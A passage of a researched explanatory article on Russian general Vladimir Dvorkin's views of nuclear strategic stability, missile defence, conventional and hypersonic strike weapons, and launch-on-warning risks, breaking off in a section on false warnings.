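# Vladimir Dvorkin on new military technologies, AI and strategic stability

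## Who is Vladimir Dvorkin, and what does he mean by strategic stability?

Vladimir Zinovyevich Dvorkin (born 12 January 1936) is a retired Russian major general who spent almost forty years at the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles. He headed the institute from 1993 to 2001. He then became a chief researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, where he has written about nuclear deterrence, missile defence and arms control.

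Much of that writing concerns strategic stability, a state of the US–Russian nuclear balance in which neither side has an incentive to strike first. Since the early 2000s, Russian officials have named a growing list of technologies they think endanger it. Dvorkin went through the list in *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation* (2019), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He concluded that Moscow exaggerates several of these dangers and that Moscow and Washington both neglect worse ones, including the decay of their treaties. He does not mention artificial intelligence by name in that paper, and the closest items on his list are cyberwarfare and "unmanned and robotic systems".

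### From submarine tests to the missile institute

The fullest account of Dvorkin's life is *An Intellectual at the Forefront of Ensuring the Security of the Fatherland* (2023), by the Belarusian historian Mikhail Strelets. It is an admiring portrait, based partly on Dvorkin's family papers and conversations with him. Dvorkin's father was a military builder who put up garrisons in Belarus, defences around Moscow and wartime factories in Siberia, and retired as a lieutenant general. The son went to naval schools and graduated in 1958.

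His first post was at the navy's central test range at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, where he worked for four years as a test engineer in the launch crews. The Soviet Union was then testing its first nuclear-powered missile submarines, including the K-19, which the European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and security experts, mentions in its profile of him. He also took part in the first Soviet underwater launches of ballistic missiles. A submarine that can fire while submerged is very hard to find, and therefore to destroy before it fires. He later made this kind of survivability one of the three parts of his definition of strategic stability.

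In 1962 Dvorkin moved to the Defence Ministry's Fourth Central Research Institute as a junior researcher, and he stayed until he left the army in 2001. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the institute as the think tank of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Its staff built the mathematical models the ministry used to justify its weapons programmes, the make-up of its nuclear forces and the technical requirements for new missiles. Dvorkin worked out criteria for comparing the Soviet and American arsenals, and he was one of the main drafters of the nuclear section of Russia's military doctrine.

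According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Vladimir Dvorkin*, he also helped shape Moscow's negotiating positions as an adviser on SALT II (1979), the INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991) and START II (1993). The INF Treaty abolished a class of ground-launched missiles. The other three dealt with strategic arms, the long-range weapons with which the two countries can reach each other's territory. When he tells Russian officials that they overrate an American weapon, he is disputing a kind of calculation he used to supervise.

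### The SS-20 and the missile that Moscow did not build

Dvorkin disagreed with his superiors long before he retired. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the Pioneer, a mobile intermediate-range missile with three warheads that NATO called the SS-20. Officials said it would replace the R-12 and R-14, older missiles at fixed, poorly protected sites. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, lobbied for mass deployment. Western governments saw this as a new threat to Europe, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, spoke of it in a London lecture on 28 October 1977, a few months after the first missiles appeared.

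Dvorkin, by then head of a department at the institute, did not think the plan rational. According to Strelets, he argued for a different mobile missile, the Boevik, which would carry one warhead and gradually replace the old missiles as they were retired. The leadership chose the SS-20, although the Boevik option would have cost far less and might have avoided the American response of stationing highly accurate missiles in Europe, within reach of Soviet command posts and strategic nuclear sites.

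Strelets took the story from a 2019 article, *Тупик средней и меньшей дальности* ("The dead end of intermediate and shorter range"), which the PIR Center's *Dvorkin, Vladimir Z.* lists among Dvorkin's publications. The story is therefore his own version, told some forty years later. The claim about cost is plausible, but the claim that NATO would have held back is harder to accept without more evidence, since the Boevik would also have been a new mobile missile within range of Western Europe.

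The United States responded with Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles, and the INF Treaty removed them together with the SS-20. Russian critics still ask why the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Dvorkin answers that it traded quantity for quality, because a Pershing II could reach its target in eight to ten minutes and threatened the central command posts in Moscow, while the Soviet missiles could not reach the United States.

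### Three ways to fight a nuclear exchange

Nuclear deterrence means convincing a potential attacker that retaliation would cause losses no gain could justify. The strength of this threat depends on the weapons the victim could still fire, so the timing of its launch matters a good deal. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for IMEMO's journal, Dvorkin (2019) sorts the possible massive strikes between Russia and the United States by their timing.

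A first strike, which Dvorkin also calls a disarming strike, is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Launch on warning is a reply sent while the attacking missiles are still in flight. Once satellites and radars detect them, the head of state has a few minutes to order the launch of the country's own silo-based missiles before the warheads land. In a retaliatory strike, the attacked country fires its surviving weapons after the attack.

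Dvorkin wants both governments to rely on retaliating after an attack rather than launching on warning, because nobody can rule out an error in the warning data. Retaliation gives leaders more time to decide and makes a false alarm less dangerous, but the missiles must be able to survive the attack. Launch on warning can work even if a country's missiles are vulnerable, provided that its sensors are right and its leader decides quickly.

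He adds that Russia already has the forces for it. In the December article he writes that planners have always used the retaliatory strike to justify the make-up of the rocket forces and the navy. But in the Carnegie paper from February of the same year, he concedes that launch on warning "might have been reasonable" in Soviet times, when most of the country's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood at fixed sites and were not very survivable. The two passages don't fit together perfectly, since a force always designed for retaliation would presumably have been better able to survive a first strike. His argument about the present doesn't depend on the history, though. He says that most of Russia's mobile ICBMs would survive any American first strike today, and that Moscow no longer needs to hurry.

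### The definition of June 1990

The Soviet Union and the United States long meant different things by strategic stability, according to *Strategic Stability before and after Cold War* (Arbatov and Dvorkin, 2011). Dvorkin wrote it with Alexei Arbatov, the head of his centre at IMEMO and his most frequent co-author. In their account, the two governments first agreed on a written definition in June 1990, and only in the most general terms.

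Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush met while START I was nearing completion and issued a statement about the talks that would follow the treaty. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the two governments undertook to seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish a suitable relation between offensive and defensive arms. According to the copy held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the future talks on stability were also to take account of the "development of new technologies".

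Arbatov and Dvorkin say that this formula virtually replaced an older Soviet principle, "equality and equal security", which had proved too vague to bind anyone. Strelets, however, praises Dvorkin for helping to write that older principle into Russian planning documents. The change matters because two sides with equal forces can still be dangerously unstable if either could gain by shooting first.

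Dvorkin draws at least three requirements from the definition. Neither side's defences should be able to undermine the other's retaliatory strike. Each strategic missile should carry fewer warheads. And nuclear weapons should be survivable, meaning hard for an enemy to destroy in a first strike.

### Why many warheads on one missile reward the attacker

The warhead requirement is the least obvious of the three, so here is an example with invented figures. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys the missile inside four times out of five.

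Suppose each side first puts its 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles in silos, ten to a missile. The attacker aims two warheads at every silo, which uses 200 warheads, or 20 missiles. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving both warheads, so the victim is left with about four missiles carrying 40 warheads. The attacker still has 800 warheads.

If each side instead puts the same 1,000 warheads on 1,000 missiles, one per missile, the attacker must fire all of them to aim one at every silo. The strike destroys about 800 missiles, leaving the victim with about 200 warheads and the attacker with none.

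If each missile carries *m* warheads and one shot destroys its target with probability *p*, the first warhead fired at a silo eliminates *p* × *m* enemy warheads on average. When this product is greater than 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. The product is 8 in the ten-warhead case, but with single-warhead missiles it can never exceed 1, however accurate the weapons become.

Both governments can make this calculation, and each knows that the other can. In a crisis, a country with ten-warhead missiles in silos has to worry about losing nearly all of them in half an hour, so it will be tempted to strike first or launch on warning. The Soviet R-36 was a missile of this type. Under START I, Moscow cut its heavy missiles of this family from 308 to 154. Dvorkin defended the cut against Russians who regretted losing the pride of their missile industry, though in the reply that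 Strelets quotes he argued from fairness, not stability. He said the Soviet Union had negotiated as an equal and the Americans had made concessions of about the same value. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based ICBMs, but it never came into force. The American Minuteman III can carry three warheads but has typically carried one since 2014.

Survivability lowers the other factor in the product, *p*. If a missile sits on a truck in a forest or in a submarine at sea, the attacker does not know where to aim, and *p* falls towards zero. The number of warheads on the missile then matters much less, so American submarine missiles with four or five warheads each can count as stabilizing while a silo missile with ten does not. In Dvorkin's account, the START I bargain followed the same logic. Moscow raised the share of mobile ICBMs in its arsenal and was to make its submarines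 safer from attack, and Washington committed to giving more weight to its submarine-launched missiles.

A missile shield that could not stop 1,000 warheads might stop the 40 that the victim had left in the first case. It is therefore most useful to a country that has already struck, and a country that fears a first strike will see its opponent's shield as part of the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 because both then thought them destabilizing. Dvorkin accepts that missile defences can be destabilizing in principle, but he does not believe that any shield now in prospect could stop a Russian or American retaliatory strike.

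Forty nuclear warheads are enough to destroy forty cities, so a leader who expects that in return has no reason to strike first, even if 800 of his own warheads are left over. Dvorkin's case for relying on retaliation assumes this, since he says that a second strike is guaranteed to inflict unacceptable losses. But if a few dozen surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, the balance is more stable than his requirement about warheads per missile implies; otherwise, the ratios matter a great deal, and so do defences. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how large a surviving force has to be, and the 1990 definition does not settle the question. On the whole, Dvorkin's judgements about particular weapons lean towards the view that the balance is stable.

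### Erosion, and a book against deterrence

The two countries did not agree on the definition for long. In their 2011 article, Arbatov and Dvorkin wrote that new threats and processes would "inevitably" erode strategic stability and make it more likely that a state at war or a terrorist group would use a nuclear weapon. By 2019 Dvorkin dated the decline to the early 2000s. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which Moscow regarded as destabilizing. The Russian defence establishment then began to speak of other dangers: precise non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberwarfare, robots, weapons in space, and the arsenals of third countries. When diplomats discussed these dangers, they found that the two sides no longer understood "strategic stability" in the same way.

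Dvorkin's emphasis changed between 2011 and 2019. In 2011 he described the erosion of strategic stability as inevitable, with terrorism prominent among its results. In 2019 he wrote that Moscow and Washington could and should avoid the crisis if they had the political will, and that other countries' nuclear arsenals had little or no effect on the balance between the two.

The contrast is greater still with *Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*, the book that made him known to American readers. In it, Arbatov and Dvorkin (2006) argued that deterrence had always been paradoxical and was now badly suited to the main nuclear problems of the day, which they took to be proliferation and terrorism. The United States and Russia still kept their arsenals ready for a war with each other that neither expected. *Dump deterrence? Not yet*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their aim of replacing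 mutual deterrence with "a new mode of relations based on mutual management of nuclear weapons", in which the two governments would stop threatening each other and treat the weapons as a shared problem. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Evseev begin with the contradictions of deterrence, survey the programmes of the five major nuclear powers and the record of arms control since the Cold War, then propose how to transform the US–Russian relationship, and finish with a chapter called "Doing away with nuclear deterrence".

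The reviewer called both men well known and respected, but answered their proposal with the "not yet" of the title. The two Russians also saw the obstacle, complaining that the countries had not developed a truly cooperative relationship, although tension had eased a great deal since the Cold War. Arbatov said at the launch in September 2006 that disarmament was not foremost on either country's agenda, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the event (2006). Joint management requires trust, and after the rupture of the 2010s Dvorkin argued for something more modest. In the 2019 papers he takes mutual deterrence for granted and asks how to make it less likely to fail by accident.

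### Unofficial diplomacy and distance from the Kremlin

Strelets remarks that Dvorkin has had fewer ways to reach the military leadership since leaving the army. Dvorkin has since put much of his effort into Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. In 2003 he joined the advisory board of the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that works on nuclear non-proliferation. He chairs the organizing committee of the International Luxembourg Forum, which grew out of a May 2007 conference on preventing nuclear catastrophe and brings together specialists in non-proliferation and arms reduction. He was a fellow of the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow centre and has taken part in several US–Russian initiatives on arms control and on cooperation in missile defence.

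The best-known product of these contacts is "How to Avert a Nuclear War", an April 2015 *New York Times* article that Dvorkin wrote with James Cartwright, a retired American general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They asked the United States and Russia to give up launch on warning, as Common Dreams reported in *U.S. and Russian Generals Call for Reducing the Risk of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2015). Cartwright was then leading a commission of military experts for Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. The commission made the same demand in Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert*.

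Dvorkin has disagreed with the Russian authorities about how dangerous the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes are, and about how Russia should react to NATO's plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. He calls both Moscow's and Washington's attachment to launch on warning unnecessary and dangerous. Strelets also credits him with a step-by-step plan for retiring the doctrine of nuclear first strike, but thinks the Kremlin will not adopt the plan in the foreseeable future. The only reference for the plan is Russian Wikipedia, so the claim deserves little weight.

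There is very little from Dvorkin himself on the war that Russia began against Ukraine in February 2022. Strelets writes that Dvorkin is confident Moscow and the NATO countries will one day return to strategic partnership, citing an online video that he consulted in December 2022 but does not date. Strelets adds that most of Dvorkin's compatriots do not believe this. In a conversation printed in the same 2023 article, Dvorkin speaks warmly of Minsk, where he lived as a boy, calls the Belarusians a fraternal people and says that relations between Russia and Belarus broadly respect the interests of both. He doesn't mention the war or nuclear weapons in that conversation.

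The latest of Dvorkin's own articles in Strelets's bibliography date from 2020. One is on the balance and scenarios of nuclear deterrence, and the other is on how to work out a missile's characteristics from its flight tests. The PIR Center's profile, last revised in March 2023, and IMEMO's undated page, *Vladimir Dvorkin*, both list him as chief research fellow at IMEMO. He is not among the eleven contributors to the yearbook by Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026), which Arbatov edited for IMEMO and Moscow's diplomatic university. His absence proves little, since he turned ninety in January 2026, but it does mean that his known views on new weapons predate the war in Ukraine and the recent advances in AI.

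## Which new weapons does he think threaten deterrence, and which fears does he reject?

Dvorkin judges a new weapon mainly by whether it could keep an attacked country from retaliating. He therefore rejects Moscow's fears of American missile defences and long-range non-nuclear missiles. He is harsher about two Russian projects, the Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo and the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile, which he thinks add nothing to deterrence and obstruct arms control.

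### Missile defence against hundreds of warheads

Dvorkin concedes that a dense missile defence could realistically intercept a single missile or even several, provided they carried only the simplest countermeasures. A Russian retaliatory strike would be far larger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) assigns 1,092 warheads to Russia's ICBMs and 928 to two types of submarine missile. If an American first strike destroyed three quarters of these warheads, about 500 would remain, and a defence that stopped nine out of ten would let about 50 through.

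Warheads also travel with penetration aids, such as light decoys that follow the same path through space. The defender has to tell decoys from warheads or spend interceptors on both. Dvorkin lists five Russian missiles, old and new, whose aids could defeat a defence of the size and quality that the United States was planning in 2019. Moscow has cited American defences as a reason for refusing to cut strategic arms below the New START limits. Dvorkin considers this a poor reason if Vladimir Putin was right in 2015, when he boasted to a group of officers that forty new ICBMs would overcome "the most technically advanced anti-missile defense systems".

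Dvorkin's historical evidence is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against a mass Soviet attack, with some of its weapons in orbit. The United States never built it. Donald Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he ordered a shield over the whole country. The system, which he later named Golden Dome, would also put interceptors in space. That May he put the price at $175 billion and promised a working system within about three years.

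Dvorkin's known writings predate Golden Dome, but Dvorkin (2021), in *Clear the Nuclear Landscape of Impediments to Weapons Control*, considered a very similar idea, a single American system on land, at sea, in the air and in space that could reliably stop Russian missiles and bombers. He wrote that Russians discussed the prospect mainly to get more money for the arms industry, and that such a system would take decades to build even if Washington wanted one. Washington now wants one, which makes his first remark less convincing. His estimate of the time needed is a claim about engineering, which a president's deadline does not refute.

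Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, recalls an earlier plan for orbital interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. It was the most advanced of the SDI schemes, and would have used hundreds of small spacecraft to ram missiles as they climbed out of the dense atmosphere. Russian designers gave the Topol-M, Yars and Bulava lower trajectories to avoid such interceptors, and protected the missile bodies against lasers. These changes reduced the missiles' range and payload. Much of Russia's present force therefore already has some protection against the kind of weapon that Golden Dome is supposed to put in orbit, though nobody has tested that protection against a real interceptor.

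Dvorkin once hoped to settle the dispute over missile defence by making it a joint project. In his undated article *Nuclear Disarmament*, he put combining American, Russian and NATO missile defences ahead of any talks on new strategic cuts, and also ahead of non-strategic nuclear weapons, conventional forces in Europe, and Iran and North Korea. This is an odd priority for someone who thinks the defences can't stop a Russian strike, unless he saw them mainly as a political obstacle. If Russia helped to run the system, it could hardly go on calling it a threat. By 2019 joint defence was no longer among his main recommendations, and he asked both governments only to stop exaggerating.

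His colleague at IMEMO, Dmitry Stefanovich, is less willing to call such fears exaggerated. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) writes that what matters is how large a threat looks to the other side. In his account, Russia developed new nuclear delivery vehicles because the United States placed no limit on its missile defences, and the United States then cited the Russian weapons to justify its own arsenal. Missile defences that would fail in a war can still start an arms race, and Dvorkin's calculation about warheads, even if it is right, doesn't rule this out.

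### How many cruise missiles would it take to disarm Russia?

The second fear concerns Conventional Prompt Global Strike, the American programme for precise non-nuclear weapons that reach distant targets quickly. Putin has argued that such weapons in effect make a disarming first strike possible and would give their makers "a clear military advantage" in a world without nuclear arms. Acton (2016) reports in *Russia and Strategic Conventional Weapons* that some Russian strategists fear the weapons could decide a major war and that Russia is falling behind. Eugene Miasnikov, the director of a Moscow arms control centre, told Bodner (2015) of The Moscow Times that Russia saw the trend as leading to non-nuclear ways of taking away its deterrent.

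Dvorkin answers with a calculation that three Russian military experts, D. Akhmerov, E. Akhmerov and M. Valeyev, published in a Russian defence weekly in October 2015. He wrote in 2016 that the United States had more than 4,000 air- and sea-launched cruise missiles but could not carry out a disarming strike with them. In 2019 he added that it could not simultaneously strike even one position of the Strategic Rocket Forces in European Russia. The experts based their calculation on the size and layout of the position and the number of missiles needed to hit a silo or command centre reliably. Dvorkin gives neither figure, but says the number of missiles needed could be even higher because Russia can interfere with their guidance.

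It is possible to make a rough version of the sum. Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of all shots land. If a shot destroys every target within a distance *r*, its chance of success is

*p* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²),

and the chance that at least one of *n* shots succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A Russian silo has a radius of about 3 metres. Suppose that a cruise missile must hit the lid and that any hit destroys the missile inside. With a CEP of 3 metres, each shot has a 50% chance, and the attacker needs five missiles for 95% confidence. If jamming worsened the CEP to 10 metres, each shot would have a 6% chance, and the attacker would need 49.

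Snyder (2024) seriously challenges the first of these assumptions in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, which discusses a Russian military journal's argument that appears to be the one Dvorkin relies on. Snyder agrees that attacking the lid is unreliable, since shielding or a layer of soil could slow the incoming missile. But in his model, a Tomahawk cruise missile can instead burrow about 7 metres into the ground beside the silo and explode up to 6 metres from its wall. The shock throws the silo sideways, and the suspension holding the nuclear missile cannot absorb the movement, so the nuclear missile breaks against its cage.

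This raises *r* to almost 9 metres. A single Tomahawk with a CEP of 3 metres then has a 99.8% chance of destroying the missile in a Russian silo, and the smaller, air-launched JASSM has a 92.1% chance. For comparison, Snyder gives 89% for the 90-kiloton nuclear warhead on an American Trident. The table applies both assumptions to the 126 silo-based ICBMs in the Bulletin's 2026 count, with 95% confidence for each silo.

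| Accuracy (CEP) | Missile must hit the lid | Missile may explode underground nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 5 per silo, 630 in all | 1 per silo, 126 in all |
| 10 metres | 49 per silo, about 6,200 in all | 6 per silo, about 760 in all |

These totals are illustrative and assume that every missile arrives, although Russian air defences would shoot some down. Only one of the four exceeds the 4,000 missiles that Dvorkin mentions. Snyder uses a simplified model of the suspension, because the real designs are secret, and calls for a more detailed simulation to confirm his result. He is also unsure how accurate the missiles remain without satellite navigation. When he makes all his main assumptions unfavourable to the attacker at once, including a CEP of 4 metres, the Tomahawk's chance of success against a silo falls to 80% and the JASSM's to 59%. Those chances are still high, though Dvorkin's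 experts called the power of such missiles against silos illusory.

The rest of Dvorkin's case is stronger. He speaks of several hundred targets scattered over a vast territory, and the Bulletin's count supports him. Besides its silos, Russia has 198 mobile ICBM launchers, which carry 558 warheads, slightly more than the silo missiles do. A strike that destroyed every silo would still leave the mobile launchers and the submarines. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy in their garrisons, but an attacker would need surprise to catch them there.

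Dvorkin thinks the United States could not launch a surprise attack, because it would have to assemble a very large force, which takes a long time and is hard to hide, and Moscow could meanwhile put its nuclear forces on high alert. The missiles' ranges support his view. Snyder gives 1,600 kilometres for the Tomahawk and 1,000 for the longer-range JASSM, so ships and bombers would have to gather fairly close to Russia. At about 900 kilometres an hour, a Tomahawk also needs more than an hour and a half to fly its full range.

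Snyder replies that an attack out of the blue is much less likely than one that grows from a conventional war. In such a war, the ships and bombers would already be in place, and Russian radars might not reliably see the missiles coming. But Russia would probably have dispersed its mobile missiles by then. On this evidence, Dvorkin is right that the United States could not disarm Russia without nuclear weapons, but he seems wrong about how safe the silos are.

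He also considers the threats one at a time. According to Snyder, the American diplomat Strobe Talbott found around 2000 that Russian experts had calculated that American nuclear forces and precision weapons could together destroy 90% of Russia's strategic arsenal. Of the 2,020 missile warheads in the Bulletin's count, about 200 would survive, and a missile defence that stopped nine in ten of those would let about 20 through. Twenty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe for the United States, but a Russian planner has more reason to worry about this combination than about any of its parts. Dvorkin asserts in 2021 that defences and precision weapons cannot affect Russia's deterrent "for the foreseeable future", but he doesn't work through the combined effect.

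### Hypersonic missiles and the fear for Moscow

Dvorkin calls the development of intercontinental hypersonic weapons "especially alarming", but he does not believe that hypersonic weapons would make a disarming strike feasible. These weapons manoeuvre in the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and many Russian officials expect them to shorten warning time and allow such a strike. Dvorkin argues that the Pentagon is unlikely to buy thousands because they cost so much, and that even thousands would not prevent nuclear retaliation. He thinks the United States wants them for a few dangerous targets that can relocate quickly.

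When he wrote this in 2016, the American record was unimpressive. The HTV-2 glider reached twenty times the speed of sound on its first flight before spinning out of control, and it lost contact about nine minutes into its second. Only the last of the X-51A cruise missile's four flights fully succeeded, covering 426 kilometres in six minutes. Stefanovich now thinks the United States may eventually have many more hypersonic weapons than Russia, which weakens the argument from small numbers. Snyder doubts that speed adds much against silos, because a hypersonic missile needs as large an explosive charge as a slow one to do the same damage through the ground. He thinks it is far from clear that faster missiles are more destabilizing.

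Dvorkin also rejects the fear that a few hypersonic missiles might be enough to kill Russia's leaders. He attributes it to "overly excited Russian experts" and compares it to a Soviet story that an American space shuttle might dive on Moscow and drop a nuclear weapon. He argues that such a strike would leave huge numbers of nuclear weapons without central control, with unpredictable consequences for the United States, and that Russia's surviving forces would retaliate anyway. Some of the command sites can also withstand a nuclear attack, let alone a conventional one.

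The first two replies are hard to reconcile, because forces that have lost their central command may not be able to retaliate in an orderly way. He also took the Pershing II's threat to the same command posts seriously. That missile had a nuclear warhead that could penetrate deep into the earth, which explains much of the difference, but it means his confidence depends on hypersonic missiles near Russia remaining non-nuclear.

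### Sarmat and Avangard

Putin presented Russia's new weapons to parliament in March 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons* reports him as saying that the United States had left the ABM Treaty and then built defences despite Russian warnings, and adding, "So listen now!"

Dvorkin has no objection to two of these weapons. Sarmat is a heavy ICBM that will replace the old Voevoda in its silos. Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle that is launched on an older ICBM, the UR-100N UTTKh, and also occupies Voevoda silos. Both fitted New START's counting rules, and American inspectors had examined Avangard at its launch site under the treaty's procedures. Neither weapon was therefore an obstacle to extending the treaty or negotiating a new one.

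That was in 2021. New START expired in February 2026, so Dvorkin's reason for accepting the two systems no longer applies. No treaty now limits strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that Russia has deployed 12 Avangards but no Sarmats yet, though it first planned to introduce Sarmats in 2018. After years of delays and failed tests, Russia announced a successful Sarmat launch on 12 May 2026, the first known success since April 2022, according to the same paper.

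Sarmat also fails two of Dvorkin's own requirements for strategic stability, that a missile carry few warheads and have a good chance of surviving an attack. The Bulletin estimates that it will carry ten warheads, and it will be based in a silo. If Snyder's figures are right, one non-nuclear Tomahawk could destroy nearly ten nuclear warheads on average. A government with such missiles has a strong reason to launch them on warning, the practice that Dvorkin most wants to end. He does not discuss this in his 2021 article, which covers only whether the missile fits the treaty.

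Avangard is also launched from a silo, which makes it a poor retaliatory weapon, according to an analysis in The Moscow Times (2020). The analysis suggests that its real use may be to destroy missile defences ahead of a larger strike. Russia could have protected its deterrent much more cheaply with survivable launchers and more penetration aids. Dvorkin had already pointed to a technical doubt about Avangard's Soviet predecessor, the Albatross project of 1987. A glide vehicle loses so much speed as it descends that a Patriot anti-aircraft missile might hit it, though it could reduce the risk by staying 40 to 60 kilometres up until it was almost over the target.

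### Poseidon, Burevestnik and the case for a hedge

Dvorkin asks in what kind of war Russia would need Poseidon, a giant torpedo. In his 2021 article he reports plans to deploy 32 of them on four submarines, with possible targets including aircraft carriers, two bases for American missile submarines and coastal infrastructure. He first considers a large conventional war between Russia and the United States, and argues that neither would start one. The Americans would not because Russian doctrine provides for a nuclear response, and for Russia it would be "suicidal madness".

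In a nuclear war, a retaliatory strike must come within a limited time after the aggressor's first launch. Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers can already guarantee such a strike, and Poseidon, a torpedo that has to cross an ocean, adds nothing. He also cites the Russian military analyst Alexander Timokhin, who worked through several scenarios in 2019 and concluded that Poseidon would be ineffective, partly because it might not survive active countermeasures.

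The best argument for Poseidon is that, because it travels under water, it might be Russia's last deterrent if a new American SDI could reliably intercept missiles and bombers. Dvorkin replies that such a system would take decades, by which time Poseidon would be "hopelessly outdated", and that the Americans might find a defence against it as well. Golden Dome has made the argument for Poseidon stronger than it was in 2021. But if the American system does need decades, Russia can wait until it begins to work before building the torpedoes.

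If Poseidon blocks a successor to New START and feeds an arms race, Dvorkin would freeze its development and stop building the submarines that carry it, but keep the existing designs and production methods "for some totally unpredictable eventuality". He prefers a freeze to bringing Poseidon under the treaty because the United States has no similar weapon to limit in exchange, and he thinks a fair trade may be impossible to find.

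He finds no realistic use for Burevestnik either. Cruise missiles with much shorter flights already reach their targets less reliably than Russia's strategic ballistic missiles, and Burevestnik's nuclear engine is meant to keep it in the air far longer. He suggests the experience of building small reactors might be more useful outside the military.

Russia has gone ahead with both weapons. The Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive* records a successful long-range test of Burevestnik in October 2025, and Putin announced a test of Poseidon under nuclear power a few days later. The Burevestnik test weakens Dvorkin's doubts about reliability a little, although one success is little evidence of how reliable a whole force would be. Neither test supplies the scenario for using the weapons that he could not find. It is less clear why he classes weapons he considers useless as destabilizing.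 He mostly means that they obstruct negotiations and provoke an arms race, and adds that they are hard to operate safely. An attack on submarine bases could also be part of a first strike, but he doesn't make that argument.

### Does it matter whether the fear is justified?

Dvorkin calculates what a weapon can do and then asks whether a sane government would use it that way. Igor Istomin of MGIMO, Moscow's diplomatic university, thinks that a weapon's features explain little about the danger it brings. In *Innovation Mirage* (2022), he argues that new weapons make war more likely because nobody yet knows what they will change, so rival states disagree about which of them is stronger. Some expect better technology to make up for smaller numbers. Others fear that they will soon become vulnerable or lose their lead, and are tempted to act before that happens.

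Istomin tests this on two and a half centuries of European wars and Cold War crises, including the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941. The Russian original of his article recounts that Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff, noted in his diary that Soviet tanks were clearly inferior to the German Panzer III. The German government wrongly counted on a quick victory. Such examples are awkward for Dvorkin, who calls it "absurd" to think that the Pentagon might choose a disarming strike, because they show that governments can miscalculate.

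The theory does not easily explain the Cold War, when weapons changed quickly but the superpowers never fought each other. Istomin answers that the innovations mostly came one at a time, and that three of the four waves he identifies still brought serious crises. He sees the greatest danger when several innovations arrive together, as in the early 1980s, and recommends spacing them out. In 2020 he was somewhat reassured that hypersonic missiles and missile defences were further developed than military AI and autonomous weapons. By 2025 Stefanovich treated hypersonic weapons, AI and military space technology as all in regular use. Istomin's evidence is less rigorous than Dvorkin's, however. Istomin admits that there is no clear test of which innovations are significant, and that historians may pick them out only after seeing their effects.

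The third wave, around 1970, was the only one that brought no such crisis. Multiple warheads and missile defences appeared, but relations improved. Istomin argues that détente became possible only after both governments understood that they could not protect their territory from a missile attack. He also notes that nuclear weapons caused less uncertainty than some earlier inventions because their destructive power was obvious from the start. Both points support Dvorkin. If uncertainty is the danger, a sound public calculation of what a weapon cannot do helps to reduce it. Dvorkin's main calculation rests on the damage that surviving warheads would do, which is the part of the balance governments are least likely to misjudge.

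But in 1970 the two governments had reached the same conclusion about missile defence. Dvorkin would have to persuade both of them again, and a Russian planner can now quote Snyder against him on silos.

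## How does he think error, cyberattack or AI could start a nuclear war?

Dvorkin mainly fears that a leader will launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning, most likely in a crisis, when people are under stress and have only minutes to decide. A technical fault or a cyberattack could produce the warning. He also thinks a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it. He has not described how AI could start a nuclear war, and his main articles on deterrence do not mention AI.

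### Minutes to decide

In *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015) call launch on warning the riskiest of the Cold War strike options. They wrote it a month after reports that Russian defence officials had advised Putin to consider putting the nuclear arsenal on alert during the 2014 Crimean crisis.

Strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to reach their targets. A satellite can detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar cannot detect the missile until it comes within range, most likely 10 to 15 minutes after launch. That leaves 15 to 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight, but five minutes at most of a 15-minute flight. The two generals give Russian leaders 10 minutes to respond to a submarine missile fired from the Norwegian Sea, so they must assume that Russian radars would detect it sooner than a missile from America. They expect American warning systems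 to allow about twice as long. Officers would need part of that time to check the data and reach the president.

Russia depended on its radars because the last of its satellites that could detect American launches had failed in 2014. Dvorkin (2015) explained in *Stabilizing Decisions* that the satellites showed where missiles were coming from and roughly how many there were, while the radars calculate trajectories and so show where the warheads will land. Russian leaders would decide only after receiving the radar data.

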